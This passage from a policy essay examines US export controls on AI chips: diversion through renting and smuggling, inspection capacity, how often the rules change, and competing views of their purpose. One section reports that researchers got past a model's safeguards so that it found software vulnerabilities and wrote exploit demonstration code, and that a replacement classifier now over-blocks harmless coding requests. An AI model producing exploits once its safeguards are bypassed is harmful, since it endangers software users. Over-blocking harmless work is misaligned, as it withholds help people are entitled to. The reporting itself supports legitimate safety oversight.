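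Refused buyers also have options other than Huawei, and many Chinese companies rented American chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, recorded when the Diffusion Rule came out, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google. He said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule makes renting abroad harder, which will push some of those companies towards Huawei and others towards smugglers.

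Buyers in China have already moved to domestic chips. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, claims that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though the company admits that reliable figures for Nvidia are hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

The Chinese government wanted this shift. It approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips, under a reported "70:30" ratio, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly told large Chinese AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. He and other officials had taken offence when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary,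 said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep the country dependent on American technology.

Tang and Tran point out that each new layer of monitoring gives China another reason to reduce that dependence. Conditions can therefore weaken the leverage that makes buyers accept them, which is a strong reason to impose only a few important ones.

### Checking: counting chips and finding out what they do

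Counting chips does not require many inspectors. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need ten more employees to carry out the Chip Security Act. If each visited one data centre a week, they could make nearly 500 visits a year. In practice they would have other duties and would need each host government's permission, but a government could still afford to count chips at the largest sites.

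Many chips may already have gone uncounted. US prosecutors say one group of smugglers diverted $510 million of equipment in 2025. At $30,000 per chip, that would be 17,000 chips, or somewhat fewer if that total included servers. By comparison, probably only tens of thousands of licensed H200s had reached data centres in mainland China by late 2026. Estimates of the total diverted will depend heavily on whether Megaspeed diverted any hardware, which the company denies. Its affiliates imported hardware worth nine times as much as the equipment the alleged smugglers moved.

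BIS would also need to know which sites to visit. Experts in a working group described by Tang and Tran thought even rough location checks would help it choose. The memo also raises the question of whether intelligence agencies are now better placed than BIS to supply the evidence needed for enforcement, since the rules increasingly depend on timely information about users.

Remote access is harder to check because a customer can divide its work among many small rentals. Some members of the same working group noted that if a company could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, the government might need to set its threshold ten times lower. For the November rule, this would lower the threshold from 12 million TPP to 1.2 million, or about 75 H100s. Cloud companies would then have to compare payment details and usage patterns across accounts, most of them belonging to ordinary researchers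 and start-ups, to find customers secretly working together.

Safety conditions require even more information. Counting chips cannot show how a model performed in tests, so either the developer has to cooperate or the company that provides its computing power has to be able to require it to do so.

### Durability: how long the rules lasted

BIS rewrote its first controls on AI chips in October 2023, a year after issuing them, and later policies changed even sooner. The 2023 revision replaced the criterion of connection speed between chips with one of computing power per area, and extended licence requirements to dozens more countries. One aim was for the controls to "remain durable", as quoted in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

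| US policy | Began | First major change | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controls on AI chips | October 2022 | October 2023 | 12 months |
| Validated end-user programme for data centres | September 2024 | January 2025 | 3½ months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Licence terms for G42 | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| Rule on H200 sales to China | January 2026 | None by early December 2026 | Almost 11 months so far |

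In the earlier invented example, a licence was worth $15 million a year to the large operator, while the security upgrade cost $25 million to build and $5 million a year to run. The operator therefore needs two and a half years to recover its money, assuming it can stop paying the running costs when the condition ends. If the government drops the condition after one year, the operator loses $15 million. None of the policies in the table went two and a half years without a major change.

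Some rule changes do less harm than others to companies that have invested in compliance. When BIS tightened its controls in 2023, these companies kept their advantage over those that had not invested. The end of the Diffusion Rule removed that advantage, because data centres no longer had to meet the rule's security requirements to buy more chips.

Laws tend to last longer than agency rules. Congress kept its supercomputer requirements of the 1990s even after advances in technology had made them outdated. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gave manufacturers three years' notice. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, suppliers of location checks will have better reason to invest than suppliers of secure data centres had. But a law can preserve a bad threshold, so it should set the duty and let officials update the threshold.

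### The order that took two AI models offline

The US government has used its export powers once to get a developer to change a model's safeguards. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

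On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and did not explain the security concern in detail. The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, Americans included.

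The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department's power to do this was not obvious. An earlier policy paper, American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, held that BIS lacked a clear legal framework for controlling exports of AI systems and described a bill that would have provided one, but the department acted without it.

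Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), citing Reuters.

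This was in effect a safety condition, and within 18 days the government had new safeguards and a promise of early testing. G42, by comparison, waited six months for its licence. Other developers noticed. Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration.

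The drawbacks were also serious. Businesses that had built the models into their work lost them without warning. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington, and the French president warned that governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

It is much less clear how much the order improved safety. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no criteria for outsiders to judge the decision by. The government may also have been motivated partly by concern about diversion. Officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too close to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications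 company.

The department could act so fast because Anthropic, an American company, runs its models on computers it can control and sends customers only the answers. It could therefore end everyone's access in an evening. Chips, however, stay with the buyer. If BIS had sent Nvidia a similar letter about a data centre in Johor, Nvidia could have stopped the next delivery, but the installed chips would have kept running.

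Published model weights, like exported chips, are hard to control after release. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone may download. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers gave it a simulated company network to break into, and it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. No government can recall Kimi K3 now. A safety condition is therefore easiest to enforce on a service that the provider can cut off, such as access to a closed model or rented computing power.

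### Four views of what the controls are for

One view is that chip controls should deny chips to rivals and do nothing else, because China lacks computing power most and withholding chips directly limits what its armed forces and AI companies can do. Before January 2026, the best chip China could legally buy was the H20, which Tang and Tran describe as about six times less powerful than the H200. A government that also asks for investment, tariffs or safety tests gives officials reasons to approve sales they should refuse. These other conditions may also annoy the allies whose help it needs to catch smugglers. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, supported stopping diversion but feared that officials wanted the worldwide draft "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks, who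 back the AI OVERWATCH bill, come closest to this view in Congress. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, as Völkerrechtsblog notes.

This position depends mainly on checking where the chips go and who uses them. A ban does little if Chinese companies can smuggle the chips or rent them through a third party. The position also depends on leverage, because a ban delays Chinese companies less as Huawei's factories expand.

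David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argue for selling chips widely with few conditions, because the United States gains most when the world builds on its technology. Developers who learn CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, write more programs for it, which makes the next customer more likely to choose Nvidia. Huawei cannot yet supply many foreign buyers, so American companies have a few years to win them, and conditions waste that time. Conditions can also affect the wrong people, as the June order did when it cut off Anthropic's own engineers. American Action Forum had warned that broad controls would similarly burden American universities, because many of their researchers are foreign.

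The leverage from these conditions depends on whether buyers can easily get chips elsewhere. If they can, conditions will drive them away. Most currently cannot, so a modest security standard would probably reduce sales only slightly in Malaysia or the Gulf. The argument is weakest for China, whose government is trying to replace American chips whatever terms Washington offers.

If American leverage will shrink by about 2030, the government should trade access to chips now for safeguards that will last, such as secure data centres, trained auditors and regulators who can test models. Tao Burga wants to reward safer chips, while Haydn Belfield and Cullen O'Keefe want to reward countries that regulate advanced AI. Buyers respond to such offers when the reward is large. Within weeks of the Diffusion Rule, Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) was advising companies on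 how to win the larger allowance for validated buyers. Companies that failed would have to compete with others for their country's quota.

This position depends on all three facts being favourable, and durability is the weakest of them. The companies that took the law firm's advice most seriously would have started paying for security measures that, four months later, nobody required. A standard written into law, or into contracts that outlast an administration, would be more likely to last.

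Some critics reject foreign conditions on chips as a threat to sovereignty. In Völkerrechtsblog, Shivam Kumar argues that one state should not decide alone who may have the basic equipment of a modern economy. A country in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier had no right to an explanation and no way to appeal. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) makes a similar case against the worldwide draft. It warns that US officials might have claimed the right to inspect servers and read operating logs in other countries, which would have turned foreign data centres into something like American "enclaves". Its example is Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Washington could have examined every site the company used in Europe. Under the draft's top step, as Fudan's researchers understand it, a buyer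 would have needed both security assurances from its government and matching investment in the United States.

Even friendly countries have acted on such fears. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski expect similar duplication in AI, since the June order showed that access can disappear within hours and that allies get no exemption at first. But they do not think most countries can train leading models of their own. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing centres and open models run on local machines.

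A country's ability to reject conditions depends on its own leverage. China can refuse them because it has Huawei and a huge home market. Malaysia has neither, so its government has mostly tightened its rules to suit the US government. Every sudden change in American policy strengthens the case for independence, even in countries that can't afford it.

Kumar concedes that any published criteria would still sort countries into groups, and that powerful states would have the most influence over the criteria. He would accept this if the affected countries helped set the criteria and could ask for a review. Supporters of selling chips in return for safety standards could agree to much of this, because auditors and equipment makers also need published criteria that do not change without warning.
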